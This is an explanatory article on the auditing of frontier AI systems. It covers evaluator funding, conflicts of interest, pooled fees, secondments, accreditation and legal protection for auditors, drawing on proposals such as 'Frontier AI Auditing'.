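Barnes says METR's main constraint is people, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is money. Both could be right, because a famous non-profit can attract large donations, but an industry of auditors needs steadier income.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators who reveal these conflicts, try to reduce them and keep full editorial control. Readers would then know who paid for a report but would still have to guess how much the payment influenced it.

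*Pooled fees* would weaken that influence. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the current system with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. If an independent board chose each auditor and paid it from the fund, a developer couldn't replace one that had criticised it. The developer could still be slow to provide information, so pooled fees would work best with a legal right of access like the one proposed in Massachusetts.

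*Public funding* would also make evaluators less dependent on developers. But METR raised about seven times CAISI's annual budget in six months, and CAISI's experience shows that political pressure can replace commercial pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that most governments struggle to keep enough experts and adapt quickly. It prefers private auditors overseen by a public watchdog, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The watchdog could pay more than the civil service. UK AISI's experience suggests that governments can also recruit good specialists if they spend enough.

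The government could also do some of the auditing until there are enough independent organisations to do it. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and a colleague were drafting a bill to set up this arrangement.

*Secondments* would relieve the shortage more directly than these funding schemes. A university might lend a virologist to an audit for three months. Her salary wouldn't depend on the developer, and the audit firm wouldn't have to find her a year's worth of virology work. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes extra training for professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students who already have many of the technical skills. But some of them would hope to work for a developer, so the cooling-off rules should apply to them too.

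### Accreditation and the firms that sell it

Accreditation is meant to show buyers and regulators that an auditor is competent. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. A watchdog could withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord on AI calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to conduct them. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality checks and, where appropriate, accreditation. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. A rule that favoured accredited firms would probably bring Schellman more customers and put small non-profits without a credential at a disadvantage.

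*Frontier AI Auditing* also had contributors who work for organisations that could benefit from its proposals, including METR, Apollo Research, the product-testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which has helped to launch a joint assurance service with an American accountants' association. These interests are a reason to examine the proposals closely, but they don't make the proposals wrong, since a rule can benefit both a profession and the people it serves, as medical licensing does for surgeons and patients.

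A credential's value depends on what candidates must do to earn it. An exam about audit procedure would suit large assurance firms, whose staff might pass it even if they couldn't recognise a bad virology question. Desai herself says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. In a practical exam, examiners could give candidates an evaluation with several planted faults, such as wrong reference answers or a badly configured tool, and count how many they find.

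Regulators could also check the auditors' work directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Frequent disagreement would be a good reason to distrust the credential.

If governments made accreditation compulsory too soon, they would worsen the shortage. The proposal would let specialists without a credential do limited technical work under an accredited lead. A biologist who has spent twenty years growing viruses could then contribute without first learning how to run an audit.

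Even accredited auditors may avoid the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could ruin them. For example, a developer might sue if an unfavourable report lowered its share price. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established standards. The protection would have to be narrow, so that careless auditors are still liable for missing problems a competent auditor would have found.
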